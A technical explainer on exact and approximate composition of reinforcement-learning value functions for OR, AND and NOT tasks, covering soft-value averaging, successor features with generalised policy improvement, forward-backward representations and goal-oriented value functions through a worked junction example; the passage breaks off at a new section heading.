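With deterministic dynamics, the optimal value for the OR task is exactly the larger of the two stored values, and this result doesn't need temperatures or exponentials. A path from a given state and action ends at one goal, whose reward in the OR task is the larger of its rewards in tasks 1 and 2. Rewards before the goal are the same in all three tasks. The path's return in the OR task therefore equals its return in one of the original tasks, so it cannot exceed that task's optimal value. This applies to the best path as well, so the OR value is at most the larger of the two stored values. It is also at least that large, by the inequality for OR in the previous section.

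In symbols, with d(s,a,g) as the best total step reward on the way to g,

max_g [ d(s,a,g) + max(R₁(g), R₂(g)) ] = max( max_g [ d(s,a,g) + R₁(g) ], max_g [ d(s,a,g) + R₂(g) ] )

Both sides are the largest number in the same list, which has one entry for each combination of a goal and a task.

We can check this at the junction with two tasks, one where only A is desirable and one where only C is. The stored values for actions a and b are 8 and −4 in the first task, and −2 and 6 in the second. Taking the larger value for each action gives 8 and 6, the correct values for a task where either A or C is desirable. The stored functions reflect only each task's best goal, but this is enough for OR because the best goal for the OR task is always the best goal for one of the original tasks.

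The proof works for any number of tasks and any goal rewards, including intermediate ones. It also allows discounting, since a path still has the same discounted return in the OR task as in one of the original tasks. Discounting is a problem for the log-sum-exp rule, however. Todorov lists equations for different kinds of total cost, and only the discounted one is nonlinear, because discounting raises z to a power.

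The first step of the proof fails when outcomes are random, because an action can then lead to several goals, and task 1 may give the larger reward at one goal while task 2 gives it at another.

### Why the rewards may differ only at goals

The proof also relies on the tasks having the same rewards before the goal. Suppose instead that an agent can choose between two paths. The first has two steps, which pay 1 and then 0 in task 1, and 0 and then 1 in task 2. The second path pays a total of 1.5 in both tasks, with the same reward at each step in the two tasks. If the combined task pays the larger reward at every step, the returns are:

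| Path | Task 1 | Task 2 | Combined task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The maximum of the stored values is 1 for the first path and 1.5 for the second, so the agent takes the second, although it would have received 2 on the first. The combined task takes its reward from task 1 on the first step and from task 2 on the second, so neither original task gives the full 2.

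This can't happen if the tasks' rewards differ at most once in any episode. Allowing them to differ only at goals ensures this, because an episode reaches exactly one goal. The entropy-regularised proof relies on the same condition. If step rewards differed, each task would have its own linear operator, and a sum of solutions to different equations generally solves none of them.

Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) call this a strong restriction in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. Their method allows the rewards to differ anywhere, but the agent must learn a correction, as in the repair described earlier.

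The restriction also disappears if an episode consists of a single decision, because the value of an action is then its reward, and combining rewards is the same as combining values. *PoEM* (2026) uses this in training language models, treating a whole response as one action. It trains several copies of a reference model, each on a different reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original. The best model for a weighted sum of these rewards can be calculated from the probabilities that the reference model and the copies give each response. The reference model's probability is multiplied, for each copy, by the ratio of the copy's probability to the reference model's, raised to the power of that reward's weight, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. This is exact only if the copies are perfectly trained, so in practice the method combines the rewards that the copies have in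 effect learned.

### The object-collecting game

Van Niekerk and colleagues tested exact composition in the same video game in which they averaged value functions. The game has six objects, a square and a circle in each of blue, beige and purple. The agent moves one step at a time in four directions, and fixed walls block its way. Every episode begins with the agent and the objects in random positions. Each step gives a reward of −0.1. Collecting a correct object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

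The agent sees only the screen, as a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels. For each task, the researchers trained a separate neural network for 1.5 million steps to turn this image into a value for each of the four actions. They then combined the networks' outputs without further training.

For OR, they took the maximum of the outputs of two networks, one trained to collect purple objects and the other to collect blue objects. In sample runs, the combined agent took the shortest path to the nearest object of either colour. The researchers also compared its returns over 50,000 episodes with those from using either network alone. They published these returns only as box plots and did not include a network trained directly on the OR task. The comparison tests whether composition is better than using one skill alone, but it does not measure how far the networks' errors reduced returns below optimal.

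The game also departs slightly from the theorem. As the paper describes it, only a correct object ends an episode, so the purple and blue tasks don't share the same goals. This doesn't matter for OR here, because every correct object gives the same reward and every step carries the same penalty. The best plan is therefore to go to the nearest correct object, and the shortest path to it can't pass through another correct object.

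A second experiment, with τ = 1, tested the weights. The researchers combined a network for the purple circle with one for the beige square and varied the weight on the square from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. For each weight, they counted how many of each object the agent collected, averaging over 80 runs of 100 episodes. Changing the weight shifted the agent's preference between the two objects, as the theorem predicts.

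They then tried a case the theorem doesn't cover, taking the maximum of the networks for all three colours and letting the episode continue after each object. The agent collected every object, always heading for a nearby one. This greedy strategy need not give the shortest route through all six, because the stored values only include rewards up to the first object.

Van Niekerk and colleagues also report anecdotally that learning the simpler tasks separately and combining them was much easier than training a single network to treat several kinds of object as equally good. With a high temperature, the single network's policy was extremely random, and with a low one, it quickly settled on one option.

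### AND and NOT

All these exact rules produce tasks that resemble OR. A log-sum-exp with positive weights is high whenever one of its inputs is high enough, but AND should be high only when both are. The rules that match the rewards at the goals are the minimum for AND and the reflection for NOT, and both already failed at the junction.

Above zero temperature, subtraction makes NOT possible if goals have only two possible rewards. The linear equation allows negative weights as long as the weighted sum is positive at every goal, and Todorov already uses components that are negative in places. Neither of the 2009 papers applies this to NOT, but the formula is short:

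Z_NOT = Z_universal + Z_empty − Z_task

This swaps the high and low rewards at each goal, so it is exact everywhere else too. Suppose that, at the junction, τ = 1, the reference policy is uniformly random, and only A gives a reward of 10. The soft value of action a is then 7.31 in this task, 8 in the universal task and −2 in the empty task. The formula gives e⁸ + e⁻² − e^7.31, whose logarithm is 7.31, the correct soft value for going on to B. Ordinary values gave −2 for the same action. The soft value of the universal task includes the routes to both A and B, so the routes to B remain after those to A are subtracted.

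But this information fades quickly as the temperature falls. If B were one step further from the room, the values of action a in the universal task and the original task would differ by less than 0.00001 at τ = 0.1. A trained network's estimates are unlikely to be accurate enough to show that difference, and at zero temperature it disappears.

Subtraction doesn't give exact values for AND tasks at any temperature. In one version of the room behind action a, the first goal is wanted only in task 1 and the second only in task 2. In another version, the first goal is wanted in both tasks and the second in neither. Each task has one wanted goal and one unwanted goal at the same distance in both versions, so all the soft values for action a are the same across versions, including those of the universal and empty tasks. Yet at τ = 1, the AND task's value for action a is −2 in the first version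 and 7.31 in the second.

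## How far from optimal is the result when exactness fails?

Without an exact rule for a combined task, an agent can still combine what it has stored and accept some loss. The average of two soft value functions never underestimates the value of the combined task, and researchers have bounded how much it can overestimate that value and found a correction the agent can learn. An agent that stores where its old policies lead, as well as how much reward they collect, can solve the AND task at the junction without further learning, but this doesn't work for every AND task.

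### Averaging soft value functions

Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, wanted to train a robot on single objectives, such as stacking blocks or avoiding an obstacle, and then have it satisfy several at once. They defined the combined task by the average of the rewards, and approximated its value function by the average of the stored ones. Averaging fails at the junction with ordinary values, but they used entropy-regularised learning, which let them limit the error:

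Q_ave(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a) ≥ Q_ave(s,a) − C(s,a)

All of these are soft values. Q_ave is the average of the two stored functions, and Q* is the optimal value function for the averaged reward. C depends on how much the two stored policies, π₁ and π₂, disagree. At temperature τ = 1 it satisfies

C(s,a) = γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [ D(s′) + max_a′ C(s′,a′) ]

D(s′) = −2 log Σ_a √( π₁(a|s′) π₂(a|s′) )

D is the Rényi divergence of order ½, another measure of the distance between two probability distributions. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows without limit as they overlap less. The equation for C is a Bellman equation with D as the reward, so C is the largest total disagreement between the policies that an agent could accumulate over the states it visits.

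The policies for tasks 1 and 2 disagree only in the room, where one almost always steps to A and the other to B. With τ = 1, D is 8.61 there. At the junction, the average of the soft values for action a is 7.31, so the true value must lie between −1.31 and 7.31, and it is 3.00. Action b leads into a corridor with no choices, so its average of 6 is exact. An agent that follows the averaged values takes action a 79% of the time, while the best soft policy takes it 5%.

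Haarnoja and colleagues also bound the loss from acting on the averaged values. The bound sums C over the states the combined policy visits, so it is small if the two original policies agree in those states. They say the bound is probably quite loose.

They conclude that deterministic policies are poorly suited to composition, because two different deterministic policies have infinite divergence. The junction example doesn't fully support this. At other temperatures, the divergence in the bound must be multiplied by τ, and the product stays finite as τ falls. The gap between the average and the true value of action a is 1.20 at τ = 10, 4.31 at τ = 1 and 4.93 at τ = 0.1, and it approaches 5 as τ goes to 0. Raising the temperature shrinks the error, but at τ = 10 the agent behaves almost randomly.

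Their own simulation points the same way. A robot arm learned to push a cylinder to a given horizontal position, with any vertical position allowed, and separately to a given vertical position. The researchers then averaged the two value functions to push it to a single point. They compared soft learning with DDPG, an algorithm that learns one best action for each state. The entries are the final distance from the target:

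| Target | Soft, averaged | Soft, trained directly | DDPG, averaged | DDPG, trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Bottom middle | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Bottom right | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The spread between runs was often as large as these differences, so the table shows only that averaging did about as well as direct training, even for the deterministic policies. The tasks suit averaging, since a policy for a task that depends only on horizontal position is unlikely to conflict with one for a task that depends only on vertical position.

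Researchers combined a policy for stacking Lego blocks on a real robot arm with one for avoiding an obstacle, and ran each policy ten times with the obstacle in place. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still succeeded in three runs. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten. Combining the policies required no new experience on the robot, but the researchers had to train a network on old data to pick actions from the averaged values.

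### Learning the correction

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, turned the bound into an equation. For a reward that gives weight b to task 1 and 1 − b to task 2, they prove that

Q*(s,a) = b Q₁(s,a) + (1 − b) Q₂(s,a) − C_b(s,a)

where C_b satisfies

C_b(s,a) = −τγ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) log Σ_a′ π₁(a′|s′)^b π₂(a′|s′)^(1−b) exp( −C_b(s′,a′)/τ )

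The proof substitutes the weighted average into the soft Bellman equation and collects the remaining terms into a correction. Unlike the earlier bound, this correction doesn't assume that the agent seeks out disagreement between the policies. It gives more weight to actions that are fairly likely under both policies. At the junction, the correction C_½ for action a is 4.31, and subtracting it from the weighted average of 7.31 gives the true value, 3.00.

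No reward appears in the equation for C_b, so an agent can learn the correction from its stored policies and old experience, without observing the combined task. But it has to learn a separate function for each pair of tasks, with b as an additional input, and Hunt and colleagues expect this to become much harder with more than two tasks. They also tried learning the correction only for b = ½ and multiplying it by 4b(1 − b) for other weights, which worked almost as well in most of their tests.

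One test was designed to defeat plain averaging. Each task gives a reward of 1 at its own site in one corner of a grid, and both tasks give 0.75 at a shared site in the opposite corner. With equal weights, the averaged reward is 0.5 at each separate site and 0.75 at the shared one, so the agent should go to the shared site, but both original policies lead away from it. The junction example has the same structure, with C as the shared site. On the grid, plain averaging failed and the corrected values gave the optimal policy. In versions of the test with a simulated arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged walker, the correction also led to the shared site far more reliably than plain averaging did.

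Even a perfect correction solves the averaged task, not the AND task. Hunt and colleagues observe that an averaged reward acts like AND when the agent can earn both rewards together, and like OR when it can't. The best policy for "go left" and "go up" goes to the top left, but for "go left" and "go right" it picks a side. The best action at the junction would also differ between the two tasks if the corridor to C were ten steps long. In ordinary values, action a would then be worth 3 in the averaged task and action b would be worth 0, so the agent should enter the room and settle for A or B. In the AND task, action a is worth −2, so the agent should still go to C.

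### Bounds for AND and other combinations

The AND task needs a bound for the minimum. Adamczyk and colleagues, whose one-sided inequalities gave the direction of the errors earlier, also prove two-sided bounds for a general function f of the original rewards. To get an upper limit of f(Q), the function has to meet three conditions, each of which lets f pass through one operation in the Bellman equation:

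- **Addition and discounting**: f(x + y) ≥ f(x) + f(y), and f(γx) ≥ γf(x).
- **Choosing the best action**: applying f to the tasks' separate maximums gives at least as much as the maximum of f over actions.
- **Random outcomes**: f is concave, so that applying it to an average gives at least the average of its results. Deterministic dynamics don't need this condition.

Here x and y are lists with one number per task. The minimum and all non-negative weighted sums meet these conditions. For several tasks, the paper states the first condition for each task's number separately. The minimum does not satisfy that version, because min(1 + 1, 1) is 1 but min(1, 1) + min(1, 1) is 2. The proof requires the condition only for whole lists, and the minimum does satisfy it in that form.

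The true value of the combined task then lies between f(Q) − C and f(Q), where C is the optimal value function of a task with the reward

r_C(s,a) = f(Q(s,a)) − f(r(s,a)) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_a′ f(Q(s′,a′))

Like κ in the earlier repair, this reward measures the error at each step. For AND at the junction, it is 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 for action a and zero everywhere else. The true value of action a must therefore be between −2 and 8, and the true value of action b must be exactly 6. The true value of action a is −2, the lower limit.

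If all three conditions hold in reverse, f(Q) becomes the lower bound and f(Q) + C the upper bound. This case includes OR and the negated reward −r. For OR with deterministic dynamics and rewards that differ only at goals, r_C is zero everywhere, and the bounds reduce to the exact rule.

The agent's loss from acting greedily on f(Q) also has an upper bound, the discounted sum of C over its later steps. One step before the junction, this bound is 10, and the agent would earn 8 less than it could have because it would go on to take action a.

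Only f(Q) can be computed without solving another task, which both C and the earlier repair require. Dividing the largest value of r_C by 1 − γ gives a limit with less computation, but it assumes that the agent incurs the largest error on every step forever. With γ = 0.99, a single error of 10 gives a limit of 1,000.

In the paper's supplement, Adamczyk and colleagues tested how well f(Q) estimates the true value. In a small maze, they took the AND of two tasks and varied the probability that an action had its intended effect from about 0.5 to 0.9. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the average gap between the minimum of the two tasks' values and the true value ranged from about 6 to about 1, and was smallest when the dynamics were nearly deterministic. With entropy regularisation, the gap changed by only a few hundredths at each of three temperatures. In another test, they averaged two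 tasks on an empty grid, each with rewards in randomly chosen cells. The estimate was good when few cells had rewards and worst when an intermediate number did.

They also used the free side of the bound to speed up ordinary training. When a network learns an OR task on a six-by-six grid, its value for an action should never be lower than the larger of the two stored values for that action. Adding a penalty for violating this limit removed the violations faster than raising the values that were too low. The returns in this test are weak evidence because either original policy already solves the OR task.

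### Successor features

All the methods so far combine the values of each task's best policy. A fixed policy is easier to work with because its value for a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of its values for the individual rewards.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, used this to evaluate old policies on new tasks. They write the reward as φ·w, where φ is a list of measurable features of each step and w is a list of weights that defines the task. The successor features of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of those features:

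ψ^π(s,a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ], after taking action a in state s and then following π

The value of the policy in any task is then ψ^π(s,a)·w. An agent can learn ψ with the same methods it uses to learn value functions, since each feature takes the place of the reward.

At the junction, four features are enough: one counts steps, and the other three record the arrival at A, B or C. Every task in the family has a set of weights, including the AND, OR and NOT tasks. The successor features at the start then amount to this table:

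| Policy | First action | Steps | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for task 1 | a | 2 | A |
| Best for task 1 | b | 4 | C |
| Best for task 2 | a | 2 | B |
| Best for task 2 | b | 4 | C |

Unlike the ordinary values, the successor features show which goal each policy reaches after action a.

Which tasks can be expressed exactly depends on the choice of features. If the agent used only the two original rewards as features, no weights would give the AND task. The weight on task 1 would have to be 0 for A to give no reward, and the weight on task 2 would have to be 0 for B to give no reward, but then C would give no reward either. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that rewards can serve as features, and extends the guarantees to tasks that the features can't express exactly.

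### Generalised policy improvement

After evaluating its old policies on the new task, the agent still has to choose an action. Running the best old policy would earn only −2 in the AND task, because both policies take action a from the start. Generalised policy improvement (GPI) takes the action with the largest value under any of the stored policies:

π(s) = argmax_a max_i Q^{π_i}(s,a)

Barreto and colleagues prove that the GPI policy is at least as good as every stored policy in every state. The proof starts with the largest stored value for each state and action. Suppose the agent follows the GPI policy for one more step before relying on those values. At the next state, GPI picks the action with the largest stored value, so the result can't be lower than the value of continuing with any stored policy. Repeating the argument for more and more steps gives the value of the GPI policy itself,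 which is therefore at least as large. If the stored values have errors of up to ε, the GPI policy's value can fall below that of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

In the AND task, both stored policies give −2 for action a and 6 for action b. GPI therefore takes action b and earns 6, the best possible return, even though neither stored policy would have taken b. The table shows GPI applied to other tasks. "With passage" means that a two-step passage also leads from the room to C.

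| Combined task | Stored policies | GPI values of a and b | Return | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AND 2 | Tasks 1 and 2 | −2, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average of 1 and 2 | Tasks 1 and 2 | 3, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 or 2 but not both | Tasks 1 and 2 | 8, −4 | 8 | 8 |
| NOT "reach A" | "Reach A" | −2, 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 AND 2, with passage | Tasks 1 and 2 | −2, 6 | 6 | 7 |

GPI is wrong in the last two rows because its values assume that the agent chooses only one action freely and then follows a stored policy. To use the passage, the agent has to enter the room and then leave the stored route. At the start, GPI values entering the room only by what the stored policies would do next, and both would go to A or B. If the corridor to C were 11 steps long instead of four, GPI would still choose it over the room, since −1 is more than −2, and would miss a return of 7.

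Hunt and colleagues describe averaging as optimistic and GPI as pessimistic, and their grid tests show the difference. GPI did well on "left" and "right", where the best policy for the averaged reward is close to one of the original policies. Averaging combined "left" and "up" well, but GPI didn't do so consistently. In the test with a shared site, both methods failed on the grid, but GPI found the site with the simulated walker.

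For tasks with linear rewards, Barreto and colleagues also limit the distance from optimal:

Q*(s,a) − Q^π(s,a) ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) ( φ_max min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε )

Here w_j are the weights of the tasks the agent has solved, and φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector. The agent loses little if it has already solved a very similar task. But the limit is often too large to be useful as a number. The AND task differs from task 1 only in the reward of 10 at A, so the distance between their weights is 10. With γ = 0.99, the limit on the loss is about 2,800, while the actual loss at the original junction is zero.

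The method worked much better in practice than this limit suggests. In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms, collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones on the way to a goal, while the rewards of the three object types changed 250 times. Successor features with GPI earned more than twice the average return of an earlier policy-reuse method, which earned about twice that of Q-learning. In another experiment, a simulated arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions also improved on the other 8.

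*Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) notes that these results assume fixed dynamics and a single decision maker. If other agents change their behaviour, the stored predictions can become wrong even though the environment stays the same.

### How many stored policies are enough?

For tasks with linear rewards, GPI is optimal if the agent has stored a convex coverage set, which is a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every such task. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) note in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* that this set often grows exponentially with the number of reward features.

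They reduce the number by combining policies more flexibly. They start from the option keyboard, an earlier method in which a second policy, the meta-policy, chooses a set of weights in each state. The agent then applies GPI with those weights instead of the real task's. In the junction example with the passage, the meta-policy could use task 1's weights at the start, where they favour action a, and the AND weights in the room, where they favour the passage. The agent would then earn 7, while plain GPI earns 6 with the same two stored policies.

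Alegre and colleagues give an algorithm for choosing which policies to store:

1. Learn one policy for an arbitrary task.
2. Train the meta-policy on a selection of tasks, using only the stored policies.
3. Look for tasks where some action would be better than anything the meta-policy can produce.
4. Learn an optimal policy for one such task, store it, drop any policies that have become redundant, and return to step 2. If there are no such tasks, stop.

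The search in step 3 can check only a finite number of "corner" tasks, where the best stored policy changes from one to another, because the largest shortfall always occurs at one of them. There is a proof that the result is optimal for every linear task and never needs more stored policies than a convex coverage set. The same policies can also be used for non-linear tasks where the best action in each state is also the best action for some linear task.

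In Minecart, a standard test with three reward features, the new method came close to optimal with only two or three stored policies. In a task where a simulated arm moves a block, the new method's lead over a GPI-based method grew as the number of features increased from two to eight. Both methods had the same amount of experience, and the new method had to use half of its share to train the meta-policy.

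Storing fewer policies therefore requires learning another function, and the proof assumes that this function has been trained to full convergence. For the linear tasks, this training happens before the new task arrives. In the non-linear test, where the agent had to collect all items of one type before any of the other, the researchers trained a new meta-policy on the task itself.

### Forward-backward representations

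Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, replace the list of stored policies with a continuous family. They also learn their own features. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) gives the current form of the method. Each policy π_z has a label z, a list of d numbers. The successor measure M(s,a,s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π_z. Two neural networks, F and B, learn to approximate it as a product:

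M(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in a reference set of states. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes F as a summary of the agent's likely future and B as a summary of the possible routes to a state.

A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of its expected visits to each state times the reward there. Substituting the product into this sum gives F(s,a,z)·z_r, where z_r is the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the reference states. Training makes π_z the greedy policy for the reward whose label is z. When a new reward arrives, the agent calculates z_r and takes the action with the largest F(s,a,z_r)·z_r. Linking each policy to a reward avoids a search through policies at test time, which could require a lot of computation according to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*.

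For an averaged task, the new label is the average of the two old labels, since z_r is linear in the reward. For the AND task, the label has to be recalculated from the minimum of the two rewards at each reference state, but this requires no further steps in the environment. The values don't combine linearly in either case, because F also depends on z.

The policies would be optimal if the product matched the successor measure exactly, but it generally can't when d is small. If d is smaller than the number of goals, some pairs of tasks with different goal rewards have the same label, so the agent behaves identically in both, even when their optimal actions differ. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) adds a step that searches the family for a better policy once the task is known.

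The method also needs a lot of data, because F has to be accurate for every policy in the family. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) reduces the amount by having the agent collect experience where its predictions are least certain.

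## What do goal-oriented value functions store, and why do they combine exactly?

A goal-oriented value function stores a separate value for every goal. Its entry Q(s,g,a) is the best total reward the agent can get after taking action a in state s if it must finish at goal g. At the junction, the ordinary value of 8 for action a doesn't show which goal it came from, but the goal-oriented function for task 1 stores 8 for that action with goal A and −2 with goal B. Taking the maximum, minimum or reflection of such entries, one goal at a time, gives exact values for the OR, AND and NOT tasks.

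Nangue Tasse and colleagues called these functions "extended value functions" in 2020. *World Value Functions* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2022) renamed them and presented them as a general way for an agent to store what it knows about its environment.

### The wrong-goal penalty

To learn the entries for goal g, the agent needs a reward that depends on which goal it is pursuing. The extended reward is the task's own reward with one change:

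r̄(s,g,a) = N, if s is a goal other than g

r̄(s,g,a) = r(s,a), otherwise

N is the wrong-goal penalty, a large negative number that replaces the final reward when the agent ends in the wrong place. For a fixed g, this is an ordinary reward function. Q(s,g,a) is its optimal value function, and with deterministic dynamics and no discounting it satisfies the usual Bellman equation:

Q(s,g,a) = r̄(s,g,a) + max_a′ Q(s′,g,a′)

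The entries for a single goal form a goal slice. An agent can use a variant of Q-learning to learn all the slices from the same experience, since every step it takes is informative about every goal.

A wrong goal, meaning one the agent reaches while pursuing another, is different from an unwanted goal. In task 1, B is unwanted, and an agent that pursues B and reaches it gets a reward of 0. An agent that pursues A but ends at B gets N.

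Nangue Tasse and colleagues require the penalty to satisfy

N ≤ min{ r_min, (r_min − r_max) · D }

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the family of tasks, including step rewards. D is the diameter of the environment. To find it, we take every ordered pair of states, work out the fewest steps the agent needs to get from the first to the second (on average, if outcomes are random), and keep the largest result. On an open ten-by-ten grid, the diameter is 18, the number of steps between opposite corners. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof use this formula in grids of connected rooms where rewards range from −0.1 to 2, so their penalty is −2.1 times the diameter.

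The junction has an infinite diameter because the agent can't return from the room to the start. But the argument for the penalty depends only on the distances from each state to the goals the agent can reach from there. The longest is 4, from the start to C. With rewards between −1 and 10, the formula gives (−1 − 10) × 4 = −44, and the calculations below use N = −50. In practice, Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest using the lowest number that the computer's data type can represent.

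### Why the operations pass from rewards to values

The penalty makes the agent finish at g whenever it can. Suppose g is within reach and, as at the junction, no step before a goal has a positive reward. If the agent finishes at another goal, its total is at most N. If it takes a shortest route to g, it needs at most D steps, each with a reward of at least r_min, and then gets R(g), the task's reward for g, so its total is at least r_min·D + R(g). Since N is at most r_min·D − r_max·D, going to g is better by at least r_max·D + R(g). At the junction, this margin is at least 10 × 4 + 0 = 40. The agent could also avoid all the goals forever, but its total would then fall without limit.

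Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove this by contradiction, but the last step of their proof relies on the unstated assumptions that steps are penalized and the highest reward is positive. If the highest reward isn't positive, the formula can fail. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and each goal gives −1 or −2. The formula then allows N = −D if D is at least 2. An agent D steps from g, where the reward is −2, gets −D − 2 by going there. If a wrong goal is one step away, the agent gets −1 − D by ending there, which is better. A lower N fixes this, so it is safer to choose a much larger penalty than the formula requires.

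The best route to g is also the same in every task, whether the reward there is 10, 7 or 0. Within a task, all routes to g end with the same reward R(g), so only the step rewards can make one route better than another, and those are the same in every task. An agent trained only on task 1, where B is worth nothing, still learns the best way to B. The 2022 paper by Nangue Tasse and colleagues calls this property "mastery".

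If the agent can still reach g after taking action a, it follows that

Q(s,g,a) = d(s,a,g) + R(g)

where d(s,a,g) is again the best total step reward on the way to g. The route total d depends only on the environment, and R(g) depends only on the task.

If the agent can no longer reach g after action a, it has to finish at a wrong goal. Its total then consists of step rewards and N, so this entry is the same in every task. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof divide their version of the proof by whether the agent can reach g from s, without accounting for the action. At the junction, the agent can reach C from the start but not after action a. Their result still holds because the entry for C after action a doesn't depend on the task.

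The three operations now need one line each. Writing d for d(s,a,g), and R_U and R_E for the rewards in the universal and empty tasks, we have

max( d + R₁(g), d + R₂(g) ) = d + max( R₁(g), R₂(g) )

min( d + R₁(g), d + R₂(g) ) = d + min( R₁(g), R₂(g) )

(d + R_U(g)) + (d + R_E(g)) − (d + R₁(g)) = d + ( R_U(g) + R_E(g) − R₁(g) )

The left-hand side of each equation combines stored values, and the right-hand side is the route total plus the goal's reward in the OR, AND or NOT task, which is the correct value for that task. If g is out of reach, all the stored functions give the same value x, and max(x, x), min(x, x) and x + x − x all equal x.

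Any other rule also carries over from rewards to values if adding d to every input always adds d to its result. The average has this property, though the product does not. Averaging goal-oriented functions therefore solves the averaged task exactly, which averaging ordinary functions did not.

### Recovering the ordinary values and the policy

A composed function has values for every goal, but the agent still has to decide which goal to go to. It does this by taking the largest entry:

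Q*(s,a) = max_g Q(s,g,a)

For reachable goals, this is the maximum of d(s,a,g) + R(g), which is the formula for ordinary values with deterministic dynamics. Unreachable goals can't change the result. The entry for such a goal is the step reward on the way to some wrong goal g′, plus N. Since N is no higher than any reward in the family, this entry is at most d(s,a,g′) + R(g′), which the maximum already includes as the entry for g′. This is why the bound on N includes r_min.

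In each state, the optimal policy takes the action with the largest stored value across all goals. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that this is the same as generalised policy improvement with one stored policy per goal. In a deterministic environment, the best plan from any state ends at a single goal, and the stored policies include the best one for reaching that goal.

The maximum over goals must come last. Each ordinary value function has already taken this maximum before the agent combines anything, so the two methods calculate different things for AND:

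Goal-oriented: max_g min( Q₁(s,g,a), Q₂(s,g,a) )

Ordinary: min( max_g Q₁(s,g,a), max_g Q₂(s,g,a) )

At the junction, the goal-oriented calculation gives −2 for action a and the ordinary one gives 8.

### AND and NOT at the junction

The table below lists all the goal-oriented values at the start for the AND of tasks 1 and 2. Action a makes C unreachable, so the agent takes two steps and gets the penalty, for a total of −52. Action b makes A and B unreachable, and the total is −54.

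| Action | Goal | Task 1 | Task 2 | 1 AND 2 (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | A | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| a | B | −2 | 8 | −2 |
| a | C | −52 | −52 | −52 |
| b | A | −54 | −54 | −54 |
| b | B | −54 | −54 | −54 |
| b | C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **a** | **largest** | **8** | **8** | **−2** |
| **b** | **largest** | **6** | **6** | **6** |

The last two rows give the ordinary values, which are 8 and 6 in both original tasks, as before. In the AND task they are −2 and 6, which are the true values, so the agent takes action b and earns 6.

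For NOT, we take the task in which only A has a reward of 10. The agent adds the universal and empty values for each goal and subtracts the task's own:

| Action | Goal | Universal | Empty | "Reach A" | NOT "reach A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | A | 8 | −2 | 8 | −2 |
| a | B | 8 | −2 | −2 | 8 |
| a | C | −52 | −52 | −52 | −52 |
| b | A | −54 | −54 | −54 | −54 |
| b | B | −54 | −54 | −54 | −54 |
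| b | C | 6 | −4 | −4 | 6 |
| **a** | **largest** | **8** | **−2** | **8** | **8** |
| **b** | **largest** | **6** | **−4** | **−4** | **6** |

With ordinary values, the reflection gave −2 for action a. With goal-oriented values, the subtraction for A affects only the entry for A. The largest entry for action a is 8, from goal B, so the agent goes to B and earns 8, the best possible return.

Longer formulas also give correct values, because each intermediate result is a complete and correct set of goal values. For "task 1 or task 2 but not both", the OR task has entries of 8 for A, 8 for B and 6 for C, considering only the action that leads to each goal. The AND task has −2, −2 and 6, and its negation has 8, 8 and −4. The minimum of the OR entries and the negated AND entries is 8, 8 and −4, so action a is worth 8 and action b is worth −4. With ordinary values, the result for action a was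 10 too low.

Goal-oriented values also distinguish the pairs of cases that no formula on ordinary values could tell apart. If the second task's goals are A, B and C instead of only B and C, its ordinary values at the start stay the same, but its entry for action a and goal A rises from −2 to 8. The minimum for that goal is then also 8, and the agent correctly enters the room.

Adding the two-step passage from the room to C changes the entry for action a and goal C to 7 in both tasks. In the AND task, action a then has a value of 7 and action b has a value of 6, so the agent enters the room and takes the passage. Generalised policy improvement with only the two task policies missed this route and earned 6.

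### The dynamics are in there too

A goal-oriented function can also show where an action leads. For every goal, the action's value must equal the step's reward plus the next state's value for that goal. A candidate next state that fails this test for even one goal must be wrong.

In the universal task, action a at the start of the junction has values of 8, 8 and −52 for goals A, B and C. Adding back the step penalty of 1 gives 9, 9 and −51, which match the room's values. The first state in the corridor has values of −53, −53 and 7, which match action b.

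The test is most useful if every state can be a goal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried it in a grid of four rooms where the agent could end the episode anywhere. They worked out the most likely next state for each move from the centre of each room. Some predictions were wrong because the learned values weren't accurate for all states and goals, but the method worked when they considered only neighbouring states and goals.

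An agent could use this information to plan, but exact composition doesn't require it to do so.

### Exact composition doesn't require Boolean rewards

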